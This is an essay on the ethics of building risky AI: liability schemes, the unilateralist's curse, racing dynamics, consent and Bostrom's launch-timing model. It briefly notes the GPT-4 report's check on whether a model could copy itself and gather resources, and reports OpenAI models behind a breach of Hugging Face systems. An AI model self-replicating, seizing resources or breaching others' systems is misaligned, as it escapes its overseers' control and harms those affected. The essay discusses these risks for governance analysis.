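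Nielsen's example of quantum mechanics shows why it is hard to keep the good effects and stop the bad ones. The same physics led to much of modern medicine and to nuclear weapons.

A benefit to one person doesn't compensate another. Economists distinguish between changes whose winners could compensate the losers and changes whose winners actually do. If AI leads to a new drug for patients in Kenya but raises a family's electricity bill in Ohio, the family can fairly ask to be repaid, even if the world as a whole has gained.

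### Harm to a way of life

Some people object to their neighbours' AI because they dislike what it does to jobs, schools and manners, even though it costs them nothing and sends them no false messages.

One answer is that this is only an unwelcome change. Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on every new building. The Catholics might well block a mosque because they believe it leads people to hell. Their distress would be real, but treating it as a harm would leave minorities very little freedom. Masley suspects that some talk of AI's "externalities" disguises the same kind of dislike. Lost business isn't always a harm in the relevant sense either, and Mill took the same view of losses from fair competition. Economists call such a loss a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through prices, and they don't usually consider it a reason to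 intervene.

The opposite answer is that a way of life depends on other people taking part. A pupil who writes her own essays can't by herself maintain a school where everyone does. If teachers redesign the work for pupils with chatbots, she loses the school she chose, even though nobody has forbidden her anything. Masley himself makes a stronger version of this argument about jobs, one that involves much more than dislike. He worries that automation could make ordinary people less necessary to the economy, and that the powerful would then have less reason to respect their votes.

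One useful test is whether a person would still have a complaint if they never learned what their neighbours were doing. Someone upset that the people next door confide in a chatbot would not, but a translator who loses her clients would still have a complaint even if she never found out why. The pupil is closer to the translator, because her school changes whether or not she knows the reason.

Even a real loss of this kind may not justify a ban. Money and retraining can replace some of the translator's income. They can't restore a custom once most people have dropped it, but that is a better reason to let schools and congregations keep their own rules than to ban AI for everyone.

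### Making the builders pay

Liability can also protect outsiders. Builders may go ahead, but they must pay for the harm they cause, so they have to decide whether the project is worth it.

American law usually makes a company pay for an accident only if the company was careless. For some dangerous activities, it imposes strict liability, which makes even a careful person pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that strict liability should also cover frontier AI. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that liability should be the main tool for governing AI, while other scholars would use it to fill gaps until regulators write proper rules.

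Suppose a company expects to earn $300 million from a new system, and nobody else gains or loses unless something goes wrong. The company and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion.

| Event | Chance | Harm to outsiders | Expected harm | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 10% | $500 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $1 billion | $5 million |

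Outsiders can expect to lose $1.05 billion on average, but the company expects to pay only $55 million, so it goes ahead.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes closing the gap with punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss. Courts would award them after a near miss, an accident that could have been far worse. If the $500 million accident came from the same weakness as the catastrophe, a court could add $9.95 billion. With a 10% chance of an accident, this would cost the company $995 million on average, which is the missing amount. The company would then expect to pay $1.05 billion and drop the project. But if $100 million of safety work would make both events ten times less likely, its expected payments would fall to $105 million, and it could go ahead and still earn $95 million.

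The scheme changes what the company does beforehand, but it would barely compensate the victims of a catastrophe, because the company's $50 billion would cover only half a cent of every dollar they lost. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If it estimated 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall by about 90%.

Near misses also have to be reasonably common. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, punitive damages would need to be almost $1 trillion, far more than the company could pay. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with enormous risks that are unlikely to give a warning. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that companies might prevent the warning accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He therefore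 wants damages to depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophe.

The incidents of 2026 also suggest that those affected may not want to sue, or may not learn what happened unless the companies tell them. The head of Hugging Face said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Australia and Philadelphia learned what had happened to them because the companies searched their own records and reported what they found. If a near miss could cost billions, companies would have a strong reason to stop searching, unless the law required them to search.

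A version of the scheme that Weil was to present at Harvard College (2026) would require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous abilities increase. An insurer would inspect the developer closely because its own money would be at stake, and the project would stop if no insurer would take the risk. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, so it too would have little reason to care about losses larger than the amount that would bankrupt it.

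Liability also doesn't cover the harm a company does by making its rivals hurry. If one developer pushes ahead and the others cut corners to catch up, Weil thinks it would be neither appropriate nor feasible to hold the leader liable for the damage its rivals cause.

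## What goes wrong when any one group can act alone?

Even if every builder paid in full for the harm it caused and cared only about the common good, letting each group decide for itself would produce too many bad projects. Groups make mistakes, and one mistaken group is enough to start a project that affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

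One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people there could have introduced them, but almost nobody had. In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### How the curse works

In a simple model, N groups could each start the same project. The project's true value to the world, V, is positive if it does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. Nobody knows V, so each group estimates it. Each estimate equals V plus an error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other groups' errors. A group starts the project if its own estimate is above zero.

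Take a bad project with V = −1, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them fall between −1 and +1. A group goes ahead by mistake only if its error is greater than +1. The probability of that, p, is about 0.16. The world avoids the project only if all N groups judge it correctly, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The probability that somebody starts it is therefore:

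P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

P, the chance that at least one group makes a big enough mistake to act, is 16% with one group, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. P approaches 100% as the number of groups, N, grows, unless no group could ever make a mistake that big.

In this example, the most optimistic group decides for everyone, which causes trouble even though no group is greedy or biased and the average estimate is correct. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

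### When anyone can say no

The same arithmetic applies if every group has a veto. Suppose a good project, with V = +1, needs every group's consent, and each group has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. At least one group then blocks it about 50% of the time with four groups, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a treaty that takes effect only after every signatory has ratified it.

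These are the error rates of four possible rules for five groups:

| Rule | Bad project (V = −1) goes ahead | Good project (V = +1) fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may build | 58% | 0.01% |
| Any group may stop it | 0.01% | 58% |
| One group, picked in advance, decides for all | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |

Of the two extreme rules, a veto is better if a bad project would be a catastrophe and a good one merely useful, while free building is better if mistakes are easy to fix and people would die because of delay. This comparison considers only which rule leads to better decisions about whether to build. Whether each person at risk has a moral right to refuse is a separate question.

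The veto problem also affects attempts to slow AI down, because an agreement to slow down needs several groups' consent. An earlier pledge by Anthropic applied only if every rival slowed too, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. With five companies and a slowdown worth +1, such a deal would fail 58% of the time even if all five were trying to do what was best for the world.

### Three remedies

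The simplest remedy is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be slow, and groups may not know who else is able to act. Sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous, as with instructions for making a virus more contagious. People who have seen the same facts can still disagree.

A group can also correct for its own optimism without talking to the others. Its decision makes a difference only if every other group holds back, and in that case the others have probably seen something discouraging. It should therefore require a higher estimate before acting than it would if it were alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for projects whose true values follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A lone group should act on any estimate above zero, while each of two groups should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of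 four for an estimate above 1.

With four groups, the higher bar cuts the probability that at least one starts the V = −1 project from 50% to 9%. It also raises the probability that all four pass up a project worth +1 from almost zero to 6%.

The third remedy is to defer to a common decision, such as a law or a vote, while still being free to disagree with it. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced safety guidelines. A national law works less well against a global risk, because the most optimistic country can still allow what the others forbid. That is one reason some people want treaties that bind all builders.

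A vote also requires deciding who can vote. If only groups that can build the project take part, the result will lean towards building, because groups that thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this flaw, since it would leave out people who refused to work on such models. It would also leave out almost everyone else the models affect. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a group that intends to ignore the result should have a vote at all.

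Deferring to one another can also make powerful groups more powerful. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the example of a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by walking out. Society is better off if the bosses don't learn to cooperate. Competing companies that agree to slow down may also run into laws against collusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some kinds of coordination between AI companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

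### Lone actors who were right

Many people now admire those who acted against the judgement of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. In their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support their advice, and that their principle might also have required Galileo to stop promoting the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun.

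*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on an online forum, adds the examples of Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It argues that societies already punish dissent in many ways, from lost promotions to prison, so another rule favouring conformity would mostly hold back progress.

Bostrom and colleagues have several replies. People may remember the lone successes and forget the failures. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. The curse may have helped in the past by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If so, removing it is a good idea only where that respect has faded. The successes of science might also amount to one large gamble that happened to succeed, which would be little evidence about whether the next one will.

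The first and last replies are hard to test. The reply about voters is stronger, because it explains why the cases of Tubman and Schindler feel so different from the rabbits. In those two cases, the people with the most at stake wanted to be rescued, but nobody can assume that people who face a risk from somebody else's AI want it built.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that the curse is serious when nothing later will catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might have side effects should usually pass it on, because drug development has many later stages that exist to catch such problems. Armstrong expects such checks to be missing with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he gives future AI as an example of all three.

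### Can rational groups avoid it?

Groups that know about the curse may correct for it. The 2013 paper describes a case in which each group sees a green or red light that is right 75% of the time. If all the groups act on every green light, they act too often. They do better if each acts on only some green lights, chosen at random.

Suppose there are 15 groups, the project is as likely to be good as bad, and the possible gain equals the possible loss. If each group acts whenever it judges the project good, at least one will start a bad project 99% of the time. Without talking to each other, they do best if each acts on only about 15% of its favorable judgments. A bad project then goes ahead 43% of the time, and a good one fails to go ahead 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the project is good or bad.

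Rational caution removes much of the curse, but it is a poor substitute for a joint decision. It requires each group to know roughly how many others could act and to trust them to be equally cautious. A newcomer who has never heard of the curse will act whenever its own judgment favors acting.

### How well the model fits AI

The model assumes that the groups' errors are independent, but AI companies hire from each other, read the same research and use similar tests, so they may all miss the same danger. In the example with five groups and V = −1, if half of the variance in each group's error comes from a mistake that all five share, the probability that somebody starts the project falls from 58% to 41%. But a majority vote, the best remedy for groups acting alone, then wrongly approves the project 11% of the time instead of 3%.

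The model also assumes that everyone wants what is best for the world. But a company earns money from its own AI, while outsiders bear much of the risk. If each of the five companies treats its private gain as worth an extra 0.5, the probability that somebody starts the bad project rises from 58% to 84%. Some disagreements also come from different values rather than mistakes. De Garis's Cosmists and Terrans could agree on every fact about superintelligence and still want different futures. A vote between them would produce a decision, but it wouldn't reveal the true value of V, because V is different for each group.

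Finally, the model has one project, which is either started or not, and its value is the same whoever starts it. Publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model nearly fits this description, because one company is enough, the release is permanent, and it hardly matters which company did it. Training a frontier model fits less well, since a builder can choose how carefully to work and can change course between models. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on how people build AI. If he is right, the same project could be good or bad depending on which company runs it. That strengthens the case for careful builders, but it doesn't help outsiders if careless builders may go ahead too.

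The number of groups matters as much as their motives. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model today, so the unilateralist's curse in training is closer to the case of five groups than twenty. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, thousands of people can decide what to do with it. Good security therefore helps limit how many groups can act alone.

### Racing to be first

The unilateralist's curse requires only honest mistakes. In a race, rivals may cut back on safety even when they know exactly how dangerous their work is, because each wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI.

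Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

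The teams end up at an equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing its own safety level alone. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, that level is:

s = μ/(en), or 1 if this comes to more than 1

Suppose μ = 1, so that the most skilled possible team leads the least skilled by as much as a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is then:

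| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |

More rivals, more hostility and, surprisingly, more information all make the race more dangerous. If two teams with an enmity of 1 each learn their own skill level, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to win. However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill level and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut them.

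If the rivals stopped caring who won, the race would disappear, but the curse would remain. Better evidence about the danger would reduce the curse but might not affect the race. Trust between rivals, joint projects and enforceable agreements are more useful against the race.

The model is very simple. It has one prize and one winner, and safety only slows a team down, whereas real customers may pay more for a reliable product. Still, companies do respond to each other in roughly this way. In 2025, OpenAI changed its safety framework to say it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI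 development. They said that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in full in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

### What one builder's restraint achieves

In the curse model, one group's promise never to build has a modest effect. If one of five groups drops out, the probability that somebody starts the V = −1 project falls from 58% to 50%. If one of twenty does, it falls from 97% to 96%.

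Restraint also makes a team much less likely to win the race. If one of the two teams with an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of their skill adopts complete safety while the other stays at s = 0.5, the careful team's chance of winning falls from one in two to one in eight. The risk of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%.

In November 2026, Anthropic tried a limited form of restraint by postponing its next model's pretraining until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.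 He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the six-week delay to its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the modeled delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he considers a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Six weeks can therefore be a real sacrifice for a company with a lead of a few months, yet barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive.

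Even a complete stop by the leader would have a limited effect. If the leading company is two months ahead and stops for a year, its closest rival catches up after two months, so the world gains little more than two months.

Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. Lifland expects this to matter more if the company continues the practice while AI takes over AI research. In his group's forecasting model, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model,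 which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

Delay is only one possible benefit. Better security makes theft less likely whether or not anybody else slows down. Amodei mainly hopes that others will copy good practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety.

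Lifland and Amodei disagree about how far to go. Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Under his plan, the main reason to act alone is to get others to agree.

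Others will find it hard to follow an example they can't check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, so the November announcement was less new than the headlines suggested. False statements to investors carry legal risks, which is some reason to believe the delay is real, but a rival would need better evidence before giving up its own lead.

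Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could provide that evidence. Anthropic promised in September to give them roughly the same access as employees, and OpenAI then made a similar promise, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

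## May builders put people at risk who have not agreed?

Outside evaluators can tell the public how dangerous a model is, but learning about a risk is not the same as agreeing to it. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) illustrates this with a taxi ride. A passenger is in the back seat with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver asks the passenger's permission to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse.

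Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote this in August 2025, just before OpenAI released GPT-5. He accuses Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of being about to risk eight billion lives having asked few or none of those people. Häggström accepts that nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, and that a new model can do far more good than saving the driver five minutes. He still thinks every difference between the two cases calls for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. But a large benefit is a reason to accept some risk, and people who want to build quickly begin their argument with that point.

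Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead, though a 1946 report by three of them still called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. OpenAI released the model, even though the report said these risks needed more research.

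### How much risk is too much?

Häggström doesn't ask for zero risk. Anyone who crosses a street has some minute chance of setting off events that end in a world war, and he would accept a model with a similarly negligible risk. At one in a million he hesitates. The expected number of deaths is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the number of people it would kill:

1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000

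That is a terrible toll for one product, but Häggström doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. If the calculation includes 10 million billion possible future people, the same risk means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. He prefers to leave future generations out, since people alive today have reason enough to object.

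In *Should GPT exist?*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working at OpenAI in early 2023, defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, that they would accept if everyone could then learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He writes that his own "might be as high as 0.02". A 2% chance of everyone dying amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

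Some readers mistook this for Aaronson's estimate of the danger. He separated the two in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, though his estimate also came to about 2%. He gave a similar or higher probability that AI would play a central part in saving humanity. He has since grown more worried. In a post about, and named after, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he conceded that they had seen further ahead than he had.

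Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release carries its own 2% risk of extinction, the probability that humanity survives n releases is 0.98^n, which falls below 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. The limit therefore has to cover all companies together, and no company can enforce that alone.

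This calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depends mainly on one unknown fact, such as whether current methods of controlling AI work at all, the total risk rises more slowly. Each safe release is then some evidence that the next will be safe, although a more capable model may fail in ways that its predecessors couldn't.

Häggström thinks the present risk is well above 10%, while others think it is tiny. Because nobody can measure it, he wants developers to show that it is small before they release a model. This is the opposite of Thierer's rule, which presumes that innovators are innocent.

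### Asking everyone

Informed consent in medicine gives the patient, a single person with no expertise, a veto, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. This veto is workable because the treatment mostly affects that patient.

A dangerous AI model could affect everybody. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whose work Häggström discusses, argued that seeking consent from everyone affected leads to a dilemma. If one person's refusal is enough to stop a project, nobody could ever build a railway or a power station. If it isn't, people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call this informed consent.

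Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* describes the same problem with proposals to alter the climate to counter global warming. Nobody can opt out of the climate, and some of the people affected haven't been born. It is also hard to give informed consent when scientists don't know what will happen. All three points apply to superintelligence too.

Wong discusses two weaker kinds of consent. Implied consent is what others infer from people's actions or inaction. AI companies could point to their billion users, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't agreed to the training of a superintelligence, and many people don't use chatbots at all. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Somebody has to imagine their answer, and a person who expects AI to cure ageing will imagine nearly everyone saying yes.

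Others doubt that a refusal should always be final. *Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that others can override a refusal of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. A similar argument for AI would have to show that refusing it is also very dangerous.

### Does a majority vote solve the problem?

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the agreement of "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence. He also wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

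Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* reports that in 2016 Altman said OpenAI was planning a way for large parts of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never carried out the plan.

A vote removes the individual veto, but the people who lose the vote still haven't consented. If two passengers in the taxi vote to jump the gap, the third faces the same risk of death as before. If two-thirds of the world voted yes, about 2.7 billion people would still face a risk they hadn't accepted. Democracies often overrule minorities, and one justification is that the losers can try to win the next election and reverse the decision. They couldn't do that after human extinction, which is a reason to require a very large majority, a very low risk, or both.

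It also isn't clear who should vote. An American election could represent only about 4% of the world's population, and many of the rest live in countries without free elections.

Truthdig predicts that the public would vote to stop developing more powerful AI. But a yes-or-no vote would not suit the many Americans who want AI slowed but also want their country to develop it faster than China. Hansson similarly objects that under informed consent, people can only accept or refuse a finished plan, when they should have helped to shape the alternatives. An election between parties with different plans for AI would give voters more influence than a single referendum.

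Aaronson points out that nobody gave earlier inventors permission to release the printing press, cars or the internet. A worldwide vote before each invention would probably have stopped many good ones. But people could change the law once they saw what cars did, and they might not be able to do that with superintelligence.

Wong distinguishes between who has the authority to decide and whether it is right to put a particular person at risk. A vote helps with the first question, but a majority could still approve a risk that it had no right to impose on the people who voted against it.

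### Nozick on risk and compensation

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treats each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Risk is hard to fit into such a theory. If even the smallest chance of hurting somebody violated their rights, nobody could drive. But if only actual injuries counted, a person could play Russian roulette on a stranger and do no wrong whenever the chamber was empty. Nozick admits that he can't see a principled way to decide, within a theory of natural rights, which probabilities are too high. He considers letting the acceptable probability fall as the harm gets worse.

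In chapter 4 he sets out three ways to treat a risky act:

- Forbid it, and punish anyone who does it even if nobody gets hurt.
- Allow it if the person compensates everyone they actually hurt.
- Allow it if the person compensates everyone they put at risk, hurt or not.

Paying only the victims, like liability, doesn't work for extinction. Nozick points out that it also does nothing for people who live in fear of an injury that never happens.

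Paying everyone at risk could work for very small risks. If each of the world's 8 billion people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death, the builders would owe $80 billion, which the largest companies might be able to pay. At the same rate, Aaronson's 2% risk would cost $200,000 a person, or $1,600 trillion, which no builder could afford because it is more than ten times what the world produces in a year. People would probably also ask for more per unit of risk as the danger grew.

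Nozick argues that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must sometimes compensate those they restrict. Suppose a state stops a man with epilepsy from driving because he might have a seizure. Almost everyone drives, and he will have trouble living a normal life without a car. The people who forbid him to drive must therefore compensate him for that disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis, but they don't owe him everything he might have gained from driving.

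Nozick requires compensation only for bans on activities that are common and important in people's lives. Nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on other people, or a manufacturer for banning an unusually dangerous process. Training a frontier model resembles the dangerous process, because only a handful of companies do it and a person can live a normal life without it. On Nozick's principle, people who banned it would not have to compensate those companies for lost profits.

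A broad ban on powerful AI might accidentally stop ordinary people from owning fast computers, or take away software that blind people use to read. Those people would then be worse off than their neighbours in everyday life, and society would owe them a substitute or the money to pay for one. This is a strong reason to write a narrow ban.

Investors have a different complaint. They may have paid for data centres when frontier training was legal, and a sudden ban would upset plans made in good faith. They could still use many of the machines for smaller models, so they would lose less than the price of the buildings. A government might compensate them for part of the loss to reduce opposition, but this could encourage others to announce projects just to collect the money. Nozick discusses a similar case, in which a neighbour plans an ugly building only so that you will pay him to abandon it.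 The deal leaves you no better off than if he didn't exist, so Nozick calls it unproductive and thinks society may forbid it.

### What could each person reasonably reject?

It is hard to tell from Nozick's theory which risks are too high. Under the contractualism that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), people must be able to justify their conduct to each other, so an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would allow it. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many small benefits to others can't add up to outweigh one person's serious complaint.

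Suppose a new model would save everyone on Earth five minutes but would kill 100 people in one village, each with 50 years left to live. Five minutes for eight billion people comes to about 76,000 years, and the villagers would lose 5,000, so adding up gains and losses favours going ahead. A contractualist compares one villager's 50 years with another person's five minutes and sides with the villager.

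Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Some look at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will suffer. They would allow a vaccine that protected every child from a common deadly disease, even if it killed one child in a million, because it improves every child's chances. Others look at what happens to the victims, and give a death its full weight however unlikely it was beforehand. They can still allow the vaccine, because the children who would die without it have an equally serious complaint.

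An AI that might kill everyone is more like the vaccine case than the village case, because everyone shares the risk. The first group of contractualists would ask whether building it improves each person's prospects. Häggström's passenger can easily reject a 1% risk of death for the sake of five minutes, but a person with a fatal illness might gladly take the same risk for a cure.

People who want nothing from AI don't automatically get a veto, because whether a refusal is reasonable depends on how it would affect other people. Refusing a one-in-a-billion risk would be unreasonable if someone else would otherwise die of cancer. Much also depends on the alternatives. If builders could provide the same cure five years later at a tenth of the risk, healthy people would have good grounds to reject the faster plan, but patients who couldn't wait that long would also have good grounds to object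 to the slower one.

### Delay also costs lives

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) focuses on those patients. Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, is also known for warning about human extinction. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a worldwide ban, that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what humans wanted might cure diseases and reverse ageing, so some people would die because of a delay, and they haven't agreed to that risk either.

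Bostrom rejects the comparison of building AI to Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to the choice of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it.

Both sides can use the same arithmetic. Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths are about the number that occur worldwide in 68 minutes. If superintelligence could prevent every death from the day it arrived, 170,000 people would die because of a day's delay. Judged only by deaths, a day's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one in 47,000, and a year's delay if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. These figures overstate the harm of delay, because new treatments take time to reach people and no medicine would prevent every death.

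Bostrom counts years of life instead. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of 1,400 years. He considers only people alive today. If x is the probability that superintelligence immediately kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

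This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33%.

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make the system safer. His formula amounts to a rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. At this point, another year of safety work would save about as much life as people would lose by waiting. The last three columns come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

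| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, when safety work is very slow, launching is the better choice even at a risk of more than two in three, because people would die before waiting lowered the risk much.

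These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each further year into the future, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once.

The launch point also depends on the death rate. Bostrom's simplification uses a rate of 1/40, which means 2.5% of people, or 200 million, die each year. The actual figure is about 62 million a year (170,000 a day), or 0.8%. The simplification gives the right average lifespan but puts far too many deaths in the early years. With the real rate and a 10% yearly cut in the risk, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%. It would rise again as today's population aged, but the waits would still be longer than those in the table.

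Bostrom's more detailed models support moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also notes that a pause could come too early and discredit later warnings, push the work into military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Replies to Bostrom

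Häggström objects that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* never mentions consent. A heart patient chooses whether to have surgery, whereas here a few people would choose for everyone. He also doubts that most people would accept a substantial risk of dying in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. A reader in the paper's online discussion similarly complains that the calculation leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replies that the paper works out the consequences of one moral view, which isn't his final view, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But such caveats are easy to lose. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, headed his summary of the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, with the words "so we should go for it".

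The consent objection also applies to a ban, since nobody has asked the dying whether they want to wait. Häggström can answer that declining to build a cure isn't the same as killing the patients, but a government that imposes a ban also stops others from building one. That is more like stopping a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer, which is usually wrong but may be right if the lifeguard's speedboat has to cross a crowd of bathers. The lifeguard may put the bathers' lives at some risk, but not a large one.

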